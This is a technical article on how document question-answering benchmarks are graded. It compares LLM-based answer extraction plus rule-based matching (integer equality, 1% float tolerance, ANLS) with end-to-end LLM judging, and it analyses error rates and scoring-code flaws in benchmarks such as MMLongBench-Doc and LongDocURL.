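# Grading Document Question Answering: Answer Extraction with Type-Specific Matching versus LLM Judging

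## The grading problem and the two approaches

Document question answering is the task of answering a question from the contents of a given document, such as a financial report, a user manual or a slide deck. Researchers use it to measure how well AI models read. A benchmark for the task supplies documents, questions about them and, for each question, a short reference answer that annotators recorded and the benchmark treats as correct. The tested model receives a document and a question and returns a response, which may be one word or several paragraphs long. A grader must then decide whether the response agrees with the reference answer. When there are a thousand questions and dozens of models to compare, the grader is usually a program.

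Benchmark designers have built the grading program in two main ways. An extraction pipeline reduces the response to a short final answer, then compares it with the reference using a rule chosen for the answer's format (number, text or list). The alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether the response means the same as the reference.

### One response, graded twice

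*MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about how many types of field sports students at Nanyang Technological University can take part in. The document is a university guidebook, and the reference answer is 4. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, responded that students can participate in "several types of field sports" and listed cricket, football, rugby and touch football. It never stated a total, but Ma and colleagues mark the response correct, and most readers would agree because the list has exactly four entries.

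In the extraction pipeline, the response goes first to the extractor, for which Ma and colleagues use another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. The extractor receives the question and the response, but not the reference answer. It must return a short answer and a format label: integer, float (a decimal number), string (text) or list. A faithful output would be "4", labelled as an integer, but the extractor has to count the sports itself to produce it. The prompt's one worked example with an integer answer offers little help, because the response in that example states the total. Ordinary code then looks up the format of the reference answer and applies the rule for integers, which is exact equality. The score is 1 if the extractor returned 4, and 0 if it returned "several" or the four names as a list. The code cannot correct such a mistake because it never receives the full response.

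End-to-end judging skips extraction. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a revision of the same benchmark, gives an LLM judge the question, the reference answer, the expected format and the full response, but not the document. The judge returns a yes-or-no verdict on equivalence and flags responses that decline to answer. For the field sports response, the judge also has to count to four, but it can see the reference answer. This makes the counting easier but creates a different risk, that the judge may be too generous to a response that never committed to a number. The rubric lets wording and surrounding prose vary freely but rejects a response that merely contains the reference answer in a long list. Whether "several" followed by four names commits to 4 is a close call under this rubric, and two judge models could reasonably disagree.

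Both approaches normally rely on a language model. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 for both: it extracts answers for fixed code to compare on one mathematics benchmark, and it acts as the judge on two others. The approaches differ in whether the model is given the reference answer and whether code or the model decides the grade. Some designs combine the two. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) uses an LLM judge on MMLongBench-Doc but shows it only the extracted answer.

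### Why comparing strings used to work

Ten years ago neither approach was necessary. In reading-comprehension datasets of that period, the answer to each question was a span, a run of consecutive words in the supplied passage. Later models of the BERT generation typically predicted the span's start and end positions, and the software copied out the words between them. A correct output was therefore very likely to be the same string as the reference. *SQuAD* (2016), one of the best-known of these datasets, scored models by exact match, which removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" and then checks whether the output equals one of the reference answers.

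Even so, exact match undercounted correct answers. In SQuAD, one person's answer exactly matched any of the others only 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches occurred because one person included a phrase that another left out, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". *Quasar* (2017) reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the reference had "zero". Both papers also report a more lenient score based on shared words, which gave humans 86.8% on SQuAD.

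Scanned documents added another difficulty, because a model can find the right words on a page but misread a letter. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), a dataset of questions about text in photographs, introduced average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) to account for such errors. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. ANLS converts this distance to a similarity between 0 and 1, sets low values to zero and averages over questions. A small misreading therefore lowers an answer's score slightly instead of reducing it to zero.

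Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020), in *DocVQA*, adopted ANLS as the main score for 50,000 questions about document pages. It suited their data because annotators had to enter answers verbatim from the page. The average answer was 2.17 words long, and more than 85% of answers appeared as a substring of the text that optical character recognition (OCR) software read off the page. *InfographicVQA* (2021) kept ANLS because over 70% of its answers were verbatim too. The same paper explains that the usual cut-off is 0.5 because a reading error is an unlikely cause when more than half of the characters differ. ANLS was designed to allow for misread characters and does not account for correct answers in different words. Earlier work had extended it to lists, and *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) adapted it to questions without an answer, while conceding that the evaluation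 of generated text "is notoriously complex" and needs more research.

Chat models answer in sentences, which none of these scores can grade reliably. The field sports response fails exact match against "4". Its edit similarity is close to zero because nearly every character would have to be deleted. Its word overlap is about 0.04, and only because the last item on its list, "Touch Football", happens to be numbered 4. String scores remain usable when a benchmark can isolate a short answer first. *BOS Summary* (2026) still applies exact match and word overlap to an older question-answering dataset, but when the model reasons step by step, only the text after the marker "Answer:" counts.

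### Generate, extract, score

The three-step protocol came from *MathVista*, a benchmark for mathematics with images. Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) observed that developers now train models to give long responses, and proposed letting the model respond freely, having a language model extract the short answer, and then normalizing and scoring that answer with fixed rules. In a preliminary check on 200 examples, GPT-4 extracted the answer text with more than 99.5% accuracy. The setting was favourable, though, because textual answers in MathVista occur only in multiple-choice questions and free-form answers are numerical. The extractor mostly had to find an option letter or a number, and the code mostly had to test whether two such items were equal.

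Ma and colleagues extended the protocol to long documents in 2024 and gave three reasons. Models ordinarily produce long responses, evaluating those responses directly was still an open problem, and the benchmark should measure document understanding rather than compliance with formatting instructions.

The last of these reasons for using an extractor has held up best. A model that reads a chart correctly but puts the number in a paragraph has understood the chart, and a grader that accepts only a bare number would penalize it for formatting. Ma and colleagues do ask for an answer that is "as concise as possible", but they don't enforce this. The second reason is weaker now, since LLM judges grade long responses directly. The final step also matters more for documents than it did in MathVista, because free text has no option letter to fall back on and two correct phrases can share few characters.

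### The two benchmarks

MMLongBench-Doc contains 1,082 questions about 135 PDF documents, which average 47.5 pages and cover seven types, including research reports, academic papers, guidebooks and financial filings. Answering 494 of the questions requires evidence from one page, and answering another 365 requires evidence from several. The remaining 223 (20.6%) are deliberately unanswerable, and the correct response is to say so. The answers to the 859 answerable questions are 299 integers (34.8%), 250 strings (29.1%), 159 floats (18.5%) and 151 lists (17.6%). Nearly half are strings or lists, the hardest formats to match by rule.

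Grading errors matter more on MMLongBench-Doc now than they did at its release. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, reached 42.8% accuracy, 23 points below the 65.8% that human experts scored on a subset of 238 questions. The best entry on the official leaderboard, a model from November 2025, scores 61.9%, so a grading error of four points would be about as large as the remaining gap.

The newer *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grades differently. It contains 1,124 questions about 273 documents, which average 51.3 pages. A language model wrote the questions, and 13 human annotators supplied the answers and supporting evidence. Only 78 questions (6.9%) are unanswerable. The tested model must cite pages and regions for each fact it uses, then put its final answer between tags. An LLM judge compares the tagged answer with the reference, so this is not end-to-end judging in the strict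 sense, because the tested model does the extraction. This approach has the drawback that Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid. Feng and colleagues report that several specialized document systems struggled with the structured output or performed substantially worse under it, although the citation rules are more demanding than the answer tags.

### Wrong verdicts, and three scores called F1

A grader can mark a correct response wrong (a false negative) or a wrong response correct (a false positive). Zhang's examples of false negatives in the original MMLongBench-Doc scoring include 1358000 failing to match 1,358,000, and "-60.3%" failing to match "60.3% decrease". Another response to the field sports question, from GPT-4 working on OCR text, gives the total as six and lists the four right sports along with "Mind Games" and "Other Sports". A judge that gave credit for the four correct names would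 produce a false positive.

Papers on this subject also use the name F1 for three different quantities. Each is the harmonic mean of a precision $P$ and a recall $R$, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. The three differ in what they count.

| Measure | Computed for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | one answer | share of the answer's words that are in the reference | share of the reference's words that are in the answer |
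| List F1 | one list answer | share of listed items that are correct | share of required items that are listed |
| Answerability F1 | a whole benchmark | credit earned on answerable questions, divided by the number of questions the system tried to answer | the same credit, divided by the number of answerable questions |

Word-overlap F1 is the more lenient score from SQuAD. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) sets this out formally. List F1 can give the same answer a different score. One MMLongBench-Doc question asks which devices a phone manual introduces for a certain feature, and the reference lists "Vision" and "Bluetooth devices". A system that names only Bluetooth devices has two of the three reference words and no wrong ones, so its word-overlap F1 is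 0.80. It has one of the two required items, so its list F1 is 0.67.

Answerability F1 measures whether a system declines when it should. A system that answers 500 of the 859 answerable questions correctly and guesses at all 223 unanswerable ones has a recall of 500/859 (58.2%), a precision of 500/1,082 (46.2%), and an F1 of 51.5%. If it instead declined every unanswerable question and no others, its F1 would rise to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues report an F1 of 44.9% for GPT-4o on this measure.

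### What a grader has to do

The obvious requirement is agreement with careful human graders. An accurate average score is weak evidence of it, because the two kinds of error can cancel. Suppose a system truly answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, the grader rejects a share $n$ of correct responses, and it accepts a share $p$ of wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-n) + (1-a)p.$$

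With $a = 0.60$, $n = 0.10$ and $p = 0.15$, the measured accuracy is 0.60, which equals the true accuracy even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong. Validation therefore has to compare verdicts one by one.

A grader must also treat systems alike. If $n$ and $p$ are the same for two systems, the formula multiplies the gap between them by $1-n-p$ and keeps their order as long as $n+p<1$. In that case, the hope expressed in *Quasar* that comparisons between systems may stay meaningful under an imperfect metric is justified. But the rates can differ between systems. Suppose two systems both have a true accuracy of 60%, and the grader rejects 2% of one system's correct responses and 10% of the other's. With no false positives, they score 58.8% and 54.0%. Zhang argues that string matching has this effect because its penalty falls most heavily on lists and free text. Zhang gives no figures for individual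 systems, but the mechanism is plausible, since a terse model and a wordy one can express the same correct answer in very different strings.

Repeatability appears to be the greatest strength of extraction pipelines, but it covers only the last step, where a fixed rule always returns the same score for the same input. The extractor is a language model, and a new version of it can change scores just as a new judge can. Zhang's remedy is to pin the judge by fixing its model version, settings and prompt and reporting them with the score. The extractor needs to be pinned in the same way.

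Finally, the grader has to be cheap enough to run on every response. Ma and colleagues note that FinanceBench, an earlier financial benchmark, has open-ended reference answers that experts must check by hand, which limits its use. Language models have made automatic grading inexpensive. Feng and colleagues tested five judge models that cost between $0.00005 and $0.004 per question, or about six cents to five dollars for all 1,124 DocScope questions. Their judge reads only short tagged answers, so a judge that reads full responses will cost more.

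## Extracting the final answer from a long response

One MMLongBench-Doc question asks for Activision Blizzard's 2019 interest coverage ratio. The reference answer is 17.85. GPT-4o and GPT-4V both divided earnings before interest and taxes ($1,607 million) by interest expense ($90 million) and gave 17.86, and Ma and colleagues mark both responses correct. GPT-4V's response ends with that number, but GPT-4o's goes on to explain what the ratio means and ends with "in 2019". An extractor that takes the last number in a response would therefore return 17.86 for GPT-4V and 2019 for GPT-4o.

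Whether an extractor makes this kind of error depends on the text it searches, the extraction method, and whether the prompt included an instruction to mark the answer.

### Reasoning text or the response alone

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before giving a response. A grader can search both texts or only the response. Searching both recovers some answers missing from the response, but the reasoning also contains many candidate answers that the model later discards.

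*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a multiple-choice question. A pattern that looks for phrases such as "the answer is B" found a match in the reasoning text but missed the answer in the response, because the model had put it in a LaTeX box and written the option's text instead of its letter. Another pattern, which takes the last standalone capital letter, returned "C", but that C was a unit of measurement.

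For document questions, grading only the response is the better default because the response is what the user receives. A correct figure that appears only in the reasoning text doesn't help the user. Searching the reasoning text would also mean grading systems differently, since some return their reasoning and others hide it.

The drawback is that a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning gets no credit. Jo and colleagues capped output at 4,096 tokens and found that 2.8% to 6.8% of outputs from five reasoning models stopped before the reasoning had finished, mostly because the model was repeating itself. Using the best pattern for each model, they recovered a correct answer from 25.5% to 42.1% of these unfinished outputs. Ignoring them would therefore lower each model's score by one to three points. Part of that credit is luck, since guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of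 the time.

### Requiring a marker

A marker is a fixed phrase, a pair of tags or a box that the prompt tells the model to put before or around its answer. Extracting the answer then takes almost no work, but the score also measures whether the model follows formatting instructions.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much extracting answers and scoring them by fixed rules understates accuracy. They told 36 open models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer, which they extracted with a regular expression (a search pattern for text) and scored. They compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy given by a language model's labels, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. They then split the shortfall into points lost because the expression found no answer and points lost when the rules scored an extracted answer.

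On mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 broke the format in more than 60% of its responses and lost 29.0 points as a result, while the 8-billion version lost 0.8. Four reading datasets, where the answer comes from a supplied passage, are closer to document questions. On these, missing markers lowered the smallest Llama 3 model's score by 18.1 points, the 8-billion version's by 4.0 and the 70-billion version's by 0.1. No Qwen 3 or Gemma 3 model in the same comparison lost more than 0.1. Requiring a marker therefore seems to reduce scores very little for capable models on passage-based questions but substantially for some small ones, although the mathematics result shows that large models don't always follow the format.

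Even a model that always uses the marker may write too much after it. The largest Gemma 3 model used it on almost every reading question, yet its measured accuracy was 28.7 points too low. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses largely to wordy answers that followed the format but failed a word-overlap test.

The wording of the instruction also affects extraction. The prompts in *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of self-correction, showed the required format with a bracketed placeholder. Some models copied the placeholder instead of filling it in, and others ran out of tokens before they reached the marker. The scoring code counted both as wrong answers without flagging them. The study fixed this by showing a worked example, asking for a terser revision and raising the token limit. It also excluded any condition in which 25% or more of the answers were missing or copied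 placeholders. That threshold is loose for a leaderboard, where a few points can change the order.

A benchmark can request a marker without failing responses that omit it, a compromise between MMLongBench-Doc, which requires no marker, and DocScope, which requires tags. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) does this on two benchmarks. It uses pattern matching first and has a small language model extract the answer only when that fails. A benchmark could also send the responses that pattern matching fails on to a judge.

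### Extracting by pattern

Pattern extractors usually try several patterns in a fixed order, from strict to loose. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) first looks for a number after four hash signs, then a boxed number, then a number after "the answer is", and finally the last standalone number. Fewer than 0.1% of responses yielded no number, but this figure doesn't measure whether the extracted number was the intended answer, because the last pattern matches almost any response that contains a digit. On the harder MATH dataset, where the answer had to be in a box, most extraction failures came from a missing box.

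How often an extractor falls back on loose patterns depends on the model. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) reports this for 13 open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Each model was told to finish with "the answer is" and the full text of an option. The extractor first looked for the text after that phrase. If that failed, it tried the text after "Answer:", then any option quoted word for word, and finally the last sentence. The first pattern matched more than 95% of outputs for ten of the models, but only 72.8% and 83.8% for two DeepSeek models. For the model at 72.8%, the extractor used the last sentence in 17.1% of outputs. Nowak and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found mainly formatting problems, such as missing spaces.

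These counts show which pattern matched but not whether it captured the right text, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The loosest rule handled a sixth of one model's outputs and about one in 800 of another's. If loose rules make more mistakes, the grader's error rate will differ between the two models.

Loose rules do seem to make more mistakes. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, graded models on problems from the Korean college entrance examination with a GPT-5 judge, which received the reference answer and the response. As a check, they also graded the 227 problems with integer answers by pattern and exact comparison. The patterns extracted an answer from 70,431 of 95,072 runs (74.1%), and the two graders agreed on 99.31% of those. Agreement varied with the pattern that had found the answer:

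| Where the pattern found the answer | Runs | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The response was only the answer | 10,483 | 99.98% |
| In a box | 34,499 | 99.95% |
| In an answer-like phrase | 13,343 | 98.89% |
| On the final line | 12,106 | 97.40% |

The two unambiguous patterns disagreed with the judge on 20 of 44,982 runs, or 0.04%. The two heuristic patterns disagreed on 463 of 25,449, or 1.8%, and accounted for 96% of all 483 disagreements. Typically, the heuristic had picked up an intermediate quantity from a long derivation, while the judge used the stated final answer. The heuristics also ran more often when reasoning was on (46% of extractions, compared with 26% when it was off), because the responses were longer.

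Park and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement is extraction noise. They are probably right, but they checked the extracted answers against another automatic grader. Responses without a clear final answer are also harder for a judge to grade, so some of the 463 cases may be the judge's errors. The 24,641 runs in which no pattern matched could matter more, because a pipeline that scored them all as wrong might reject far more correct answers than the heuristics misread.

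Integer answers to mathematics problems are among the easiest for a pattern to extract. A response about a financial report also contains years, page numbers and table entries that a pattern could mistake for the answer, so the heuristic error rate on documents is likely to be above 1.8%. For names and lists, there is no simple rule like "take the last number", so without a marker a pattern has little to search for. This is the main reason to use a language model as the extractor on document benchmarks.

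### The MMLongBench-Doc extraction prompt

A language-model extractor requires one more model call per response, but the call is short because it doesn't include the document. The extractor, rather than the tested model, must follow the formatting instructions, and its prompt becomes part of the benchmark.

The prompt that Ma and colleagues wrote asks GPT-4o for a concise answer and one of the four format labels, but it doesn't define the formats. It relies on four worked examples:

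- A care-home inspection report addresses five questions about the services, and the response numbers them. The extracted answer is a list of the five. As printed in the paper, this list contains copying errors such as "servife" for "service", which makes it a poor model of faithful extraction.
- A response states that a care provider breached ten regulations, then lists ten breaches. The extracted answer is the integer 10. The list names some regulations more than once, and a careful reader could count only eight different ones. The example therefore favours the stated total over a recount.
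- A question asks what share of Chinese people pay as much or more attention to politics since Trump's election. The response explains that the survey concentrates on Americans and gives no such figure. The extracted answer is "Not answerable".
- A question asks how many quotations come from men over 50. The response complains that the image is too small and blurry to read. The extracted answer is "Fail to answer".

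In the last two examples, "Not answerable" means the model looked for the information and reported that it isn't in the document, which is the correct response to an unanswerable question. "Fail to answer" means the model couldn't read or understand what it received. Without this distinction, a model that couldn't read any pages could score 20.6%, the share of unanswerable questions, by responding every time that it couldn't read the document.

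Some responses fit neither label. When asked which devices a phone manual introduces for a certain feature, GPT-4V described the manual in general terms and invited further questions. On the interest coverage question, Gemini 1.5 Pro explained the formula and identified the page with both figures but didn't do the division. Neither response gives an answer, states that the document lacks one or reports trouble reading it, so the extractor has to choose an output without a rule for these cases.

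The examples also leave out two of the four answer formats, decimal numbers and plain strings, which make up 409 of the 859 answerable questions. The prompt has no instructions for handling units, corrections or hedges.

### How an extractor changes the answer

Language-model extractors can also mistake an intermediate figure for the final answer, which can favour the tested model. One MMLongBench-Doc question asks for the absolute percentage drop in a score after removing part of a system. GPT-4o correctly found the two scores and subtracted 72.0 from 74.3 to get 2.3. It then divided by 74.3 and gave the relative drop, 3.1%, as its answer. An extractor that returned 2.3 would have produced a false positive, because the response would have been marked correct despite its wrong final answer.

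The extractor can make a similar repair to a count. GPT-4o was asked how many quizzes there are in units 4, 5 and 6 of a course. It listed one quiz for unit 4, none for unit 5 and one for unit 6, but gave the total as three. The extractor should return 3, even though that total is wrong. If it counts the quizzes in the list itself, it returns 2 and corrects the model's arithmetic.

The field sports response, by contrast, only implies its total, so the extractor has to count the sports instead of listing them. A workable instruction would be to use the stated total if there is one and count otherwise. The example with ten regulations implies the first half of this rule, but nothing in the prompt covers the second. Withholding the reference answer keeps the extractor from steering towards it, but the extractor can still solve part of the problem using the question and the response.

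Self-corrections complicate extraction because the response contains two answers and only the later one counts. Suppose a response gives a company's office count as 12, then cites an appendix showing that one has closed and corrects the count to 11. An extractor that stops at the first clear statement returns 12. For this reason, Jo and colleagues designed their patterns to take the last match. That works for corrections, but it fails when a response states its answer first and mentions other candidates afterwards.

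Shortening an answer risks losing a unit or a qualifier. If "60.3% decrease" becomes "60.3%", the scoring code can no longer distinguish a fall from a rise. If "$1,607 million" becomes "1607", the score depends on whether the annotator wrote the reference answer in millions.

Hedges are easy to confuse with refusals. Two text-only models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, received a machine-read version of the Activision Blizzard report, and both began by saying that the interest coverage ratio was "not explicitly stated". GPT-4 then refused, concluding that it couldn't calculate the ratio, while Mixtral calculated a ratio of 58.32. Because that figure is wrong, extracting "Not answerable" from Mixtral's response would not change its accuracy, but it would change answerability F1, whose precision counts only attempted questions. If the figure were correct, the same misreading would produce a false negative.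 If the question were unanswerable, it would turn an invented number into a correct refusal.

A response that hits the token limit may contain no final answer. If the interest coverage response stopped after "interest expense is $90 million", a last-number pattern would return 90. A language-model extractor might also return 90, or it might return "Fail to answer" or do the division itself. Ma and colleagues allowed 1,024 output tokens, which was plenty for short answers from the chat models of 2024 but may be far too few for a reasoning model if the limit includes its reasoning. In the mathematics runs of Park and colleagues, GPT-5.1 averaged 6,587 tokens per problem at its high reasoning setting. Document questions may need fewer, but anyone who reuses the 1,024-token limit should count truncated responses separately from wrong ones.

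### How often language-model extractors fail

Ma and colleagues examined a random sample of 72 GPT-4o responses that their pipeline had scored as errors, looking for the cause of each. They attribute 10% of them, about seven responses, to the extractor. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on the benchmark, so roughly 57% of its responses counted as errors. If the extractor caused a tenth of those, it lowered the score by between five and six points. Because the sample included only responses scored as wrong, it can't be used to find cases in which the extractor helped.

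In a separate check, Ma and colleagues found a similar figure when they graded 100 responses each from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by hand. The extractor caused the pipeline's grade to differ from theirs on four GPT-4o responses and two Gemini responses.

Audits on other tasks found lower error rates. *LogicSkills* (2026), a formal logic benchmark, had GPT-4o screen 100 extractions for faithfulness, and a person reviewed the five it flagged and ten others. One was clearly wrong because the extractor kept an assignment that the tested model later revised, and another was ambiguous. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models judge their own certainty, used Qwen3-32B to extract and grade answers. An audit of 200 cases found one true grading error (0.5%) and one case in which the extractor returned nothing although the response stated an answer.

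The error rate was higher on MMLongBench-Doc (2% to 4%) than in these two audits (0.5% to 2%). Answers may be harder to extract from document responses, or the difference may come from how the errors were checked. In these two audits, people read only a minority of the cases, namely those flagged by an automatic screen and ten others, so an error that the screen missed was unlikely to be found. The MMLongBench-Doc figures are the most relevant for document questions, but they describe a 2024 extractor, and a current model might do better with the same prompt.

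### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues propose a different method called Answer Regeneration. It gives the tested model its original prompt and its full output, adds the word "Answer:", and runs the model again with reasoning switched off. The continuation is usually short enough for simple code to handle. On multiple-choice questions, the grader can instead take the option the model assigns the highest probability.

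Jo and colleagues compared regeneration with five pattern extractors on five reasoning models, using the multiple-choice test MMLU. Regeneration scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best pattern for each model. The choice of pattern also changed the models' ranking. A strict pattern put Qwen3-8B ahead of the larger Qwen3 models, and a looser one put Qwen3-14B first. With regeneration, the order followed size, with Qwen3-32B first. Jo and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but an expected ranking is weak evidence of correct extraction. Better evidence comes from their human check of 300 outputs where regeneration and the patterns disagreed. The regenerated answer matched the human reading much more often than the patterns did.

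The differences were larger on GSM8K, where Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% with the strictest pattern and 95.0% with regeneration. For Qwen3-8B, however, one pattern scored slightly higher than regeneration (91.9% against 91.1%). People who examined the GSM8K disagreements found the regenerated answer correct in 16.3% of them and the extracted answer correct in 6.1%, so neither was right in most.

TriviaQA is the study's task most like document question answering, because its answers are free text. Regeneration raised scores on it by 2.8 to 20.2 points over pattern extraction. However, its questions come without a long document, and the dataset supplies many accepted variants of each answer, whereas document benchmarks usually do not.

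Regeneration also carries a strong risk of repair, because the model sees the question again and can simply answer it. Qwen3-32B gets 78.4% on MMLU without any reasoning, so when its first output stops before reaching a conclusion, the second call can supply an answer that the output never contained. One result suggests that this happens. Outputs from a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.8% when the same model restated the answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Some of the difference may come from better reading, but some of the answers were probably Qwen's own. But three models with about a billion parameters or fewer restated Qwen3-32B's answers almost as successfully as Qwen3-32B itself (86.3% to 86.9%, against 87.1%). Such small models could hardly have solved the questions, so regeneration must be mostly extraction.

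The method uses many tokens on long documents because the second call repeats the original prompt, including the document, which averages 21,214 tokens of text in MMLongBench-Doc. Leaving the document out of the second call would avoid most of those tokens and would also remove the evidence the model needs to answer afresh. The method would then be close to the extractor that Ma and colleagues use, except that each tested model would extract its own answers. A weak model could lose points both for reading the document badly and for restating its answer badly. Jo and colleagues accept this and recommend using the tested model, because they regard the final answering step as part of what the benchmark should measure. For a benchmark of document understanding, a single pinned extractor seems fairer because it processes every system's responses in the same way.

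## Matching numbers and short text

After extraction, ordinary code compares the short answer with the reference. For answers that aren't lists, Ma and colleagues publish these rules:

| Reference answer | Test | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | the numbers are equal | 0 or 1 |
| Float | the numbers differ by no more than 1% | 0 or 1 |
| String that looks like a telephone number, email or web address, file name, date or time | the strings are identical | 0 or 1 |
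| Any other string | ANLS with a threshold of 0.5 | 0, or a value from 0.5 to 1 |

A working program also needs rules for details such as how to read "21%" or "$1,607 million". The public repository *Welcome to LongDocURL!* contains one example, the scoring code for LongDocURL, a similar benchmark with 2,325 questions about 396 PDF documents. Like MMLongBench-Doc, LongDocURL uses GPT-4o as its extractor, and it has the same four answer formats, 1% tolerance and ANLS threshold. According to Zhang, however, the MMLongBench-Doc scorer fails when converting "21%" to an integer, whereas LongDocURL's code removes the percent sign first.

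### Integers and decimals

Exact equality suits counts, because an answer of 5 is wrong when the reference is 4. Most of the trouble comes from converting text to a number. Python's integer conversion rejects "1,358,000", so a scorer has to remove the commas first or it will mark a correct answer wrong. LongDocURL's code removes commas, currency signs and percent signs, but it rejects "four", "4.0" and "about 1,700" when the reference is the same number in digits.

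A correct number can score 0 if it contains a comma. A comment in the code gives 96,395 as an example of a number it should accept. But before scoring, the evaluation script passes the extractor's output to Python's `eval` function, which interprets 96,395 as a pair of numbers, 96 and 395. Python writes a pair in parentheses, and the cleaning step deletes anything in parentheses, so nothing remains to compare. An extractor that leaves out the comma avoids the problem.

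For decimals, the 1% tolerance mainly allows for differences in rounding. In the interest coverage question, the exact ratio is 17.8556. The annotator apparently truncated it to 17.85, while the models rounded it to 17.86. These differ by 0.06%, so the models get credit.

The same tolerance lets some misreadings through. If the reference is 45.2, any answer from about 44.75 to 45.65 scores 1, including a chart label misread as 45.6. Because the tolerance is relative, it is widest for large numbers (about 16 million for a reference of 1,607 million) and can be too narrow for small ones. If the reference is 2.3, an answer of 2.33 fails, even though it rounds to 2.3. Rounding to one decimal place can shift a value by up to 0.05, which is more than 1% of any number below 5.

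The scorer could instead round the answer to the reference's number of decimal places and then require equality. This would reject 45.6 and accept 2.33, but it would also reject 17.86 against 17.85. No simple numerical rule gets all three cases right, because the scorer can't distinguish a small difference caused by rounding from one caused by misreading.

Percentages raise a similar problem, since 45.2% and 0.452 are the same quantity. LongDocURL's code accepts an answer that equals the reference, the reference divided by 100, or the reference multiplied by 100. This handles 0.452 correctly, but it also accepts 60% when the reference is 0.6%, because the code has already discarded both percent signs. A safer program would keep the signs and convert only when just one of the two values has one.

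### Signs, units and scale words

Zhang's example answers, "-60.3%" and "60.3% decrease", don't match under either the decimal rule or the text rule. The word "decrease" prevents conversion to a number, and the two strings have too few characters in common to pass the ANLS threshold. Deleting the word would make conversion possible, but the scorer would then reject -60.3% and accept a 60.3% rise. The scorer has to convert "decrease" to a minus sign, along with "fell by", "down" and every other wording that annotators or models might use. Accountants also write negative numbers in parentheses, as in (16.1%), which LongDocURL's cleaning step would delete.

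Units cause both false matches and false mismatches. LongDocURL's code strips a short list of units, including kg, mm, m, acres, minutes and miles, without converting anything, so 30 mm matches 30 m and 2 hours fails to match 120 minutes. The code also reduces "5 km" to "5 k", which isn't a number, so a decimal reference of "5 km" wouldn't match an identical answer.

The code also removes "thousand", "million" and "billion" from the end of an answer. As a result, $1.6 million matches $1.6 billion, which is a thousand times larger, but $1,607 million doesn't match $1.607 billion, which is the same amount.

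Ordinary code could convert units and scales, but a programmer would have to anticipate every form in the documents. *Omni-R1* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reasoning with images, leaves this to an LLM judge, whose prompt requires the values to match after conversion. It is simpler to put the unit in the question. If the question specifies revenue in millions of dollars, the extractor can return a bare number and the scorer has nothing to convert.

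### Edit distance on short text

ANLS starts from the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, $d(r,a)$ between the reference $r$ and the answer $a$. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity:

$$s(r,a) = 1 - \frac{d(r,a)}{\max(|r|,|a|)}$$

The answer's score is $s$ if $s$ reaches the threshold of 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Programs differ on a similarity of exactly 0.5. *ANLS*, a PyPI package adapted from the InfographicVQA competition script, keeps it, while LongDocURL's code sets it to zero. For example, "East" and "West" are four characters long and two edits apart, so their similarity is 0.5. Answering "West" when the reference is "East" therefore scores 0.5 with *ANLS* and 0 with LongDocURL's code.

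Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, illustrate the intended use of ANLS with "app1e", a misreading of "apple" that scores 0.80. They also report two model answers to a question about which age group uses social media most. These appear below with some other pairs, all in lower case:

| Reference | Answer | Edits | Longer length | Score | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
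| apple | app1e | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | yes, with a misread letter |
| operations activities | operating activities | 2 | 21 | 0.90 | yes |
| decrease | increase | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | no |
| approved | not approved | 4 | 12 | 0.67 | no |
| 18-29 year olds | 18-24 year olds | 1 | 15 | 0.93 | no |
| 18-29 year olds | 18-29 group | 7 | 15 | 0.53 | yes |
| physician | doctor | 8 | 9 | 0 | yes |

ANLS gives "18-24 year olds", the wrong age group, 0.93 and "18-29 group", the right one, 0.53. Changing the threshold wouldn't help because ANLS counts every edit equally, whether it changes a letter in a misspelled word or the digit that matters most. A threshold of 0.8 would reject "increase", but it would also reject "18-29 group" and still accept "18-24 year olds". In longer answers, each edit lowers the score less, even if it is a wrong digit or an added "not".

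These examples also show that the original metric gives partial credit, so Zhang's criticism that it tests whether strings are identical needs qualifying. Zhang cites "operating activities" as a mismatch, but it would lose only a tenth of a point under the published text rule. The larger error in the table is the 0.75 for "increase". These fractions count towards a system's accuracy, so four opposite answers scored this way would add as much as three correct ones.

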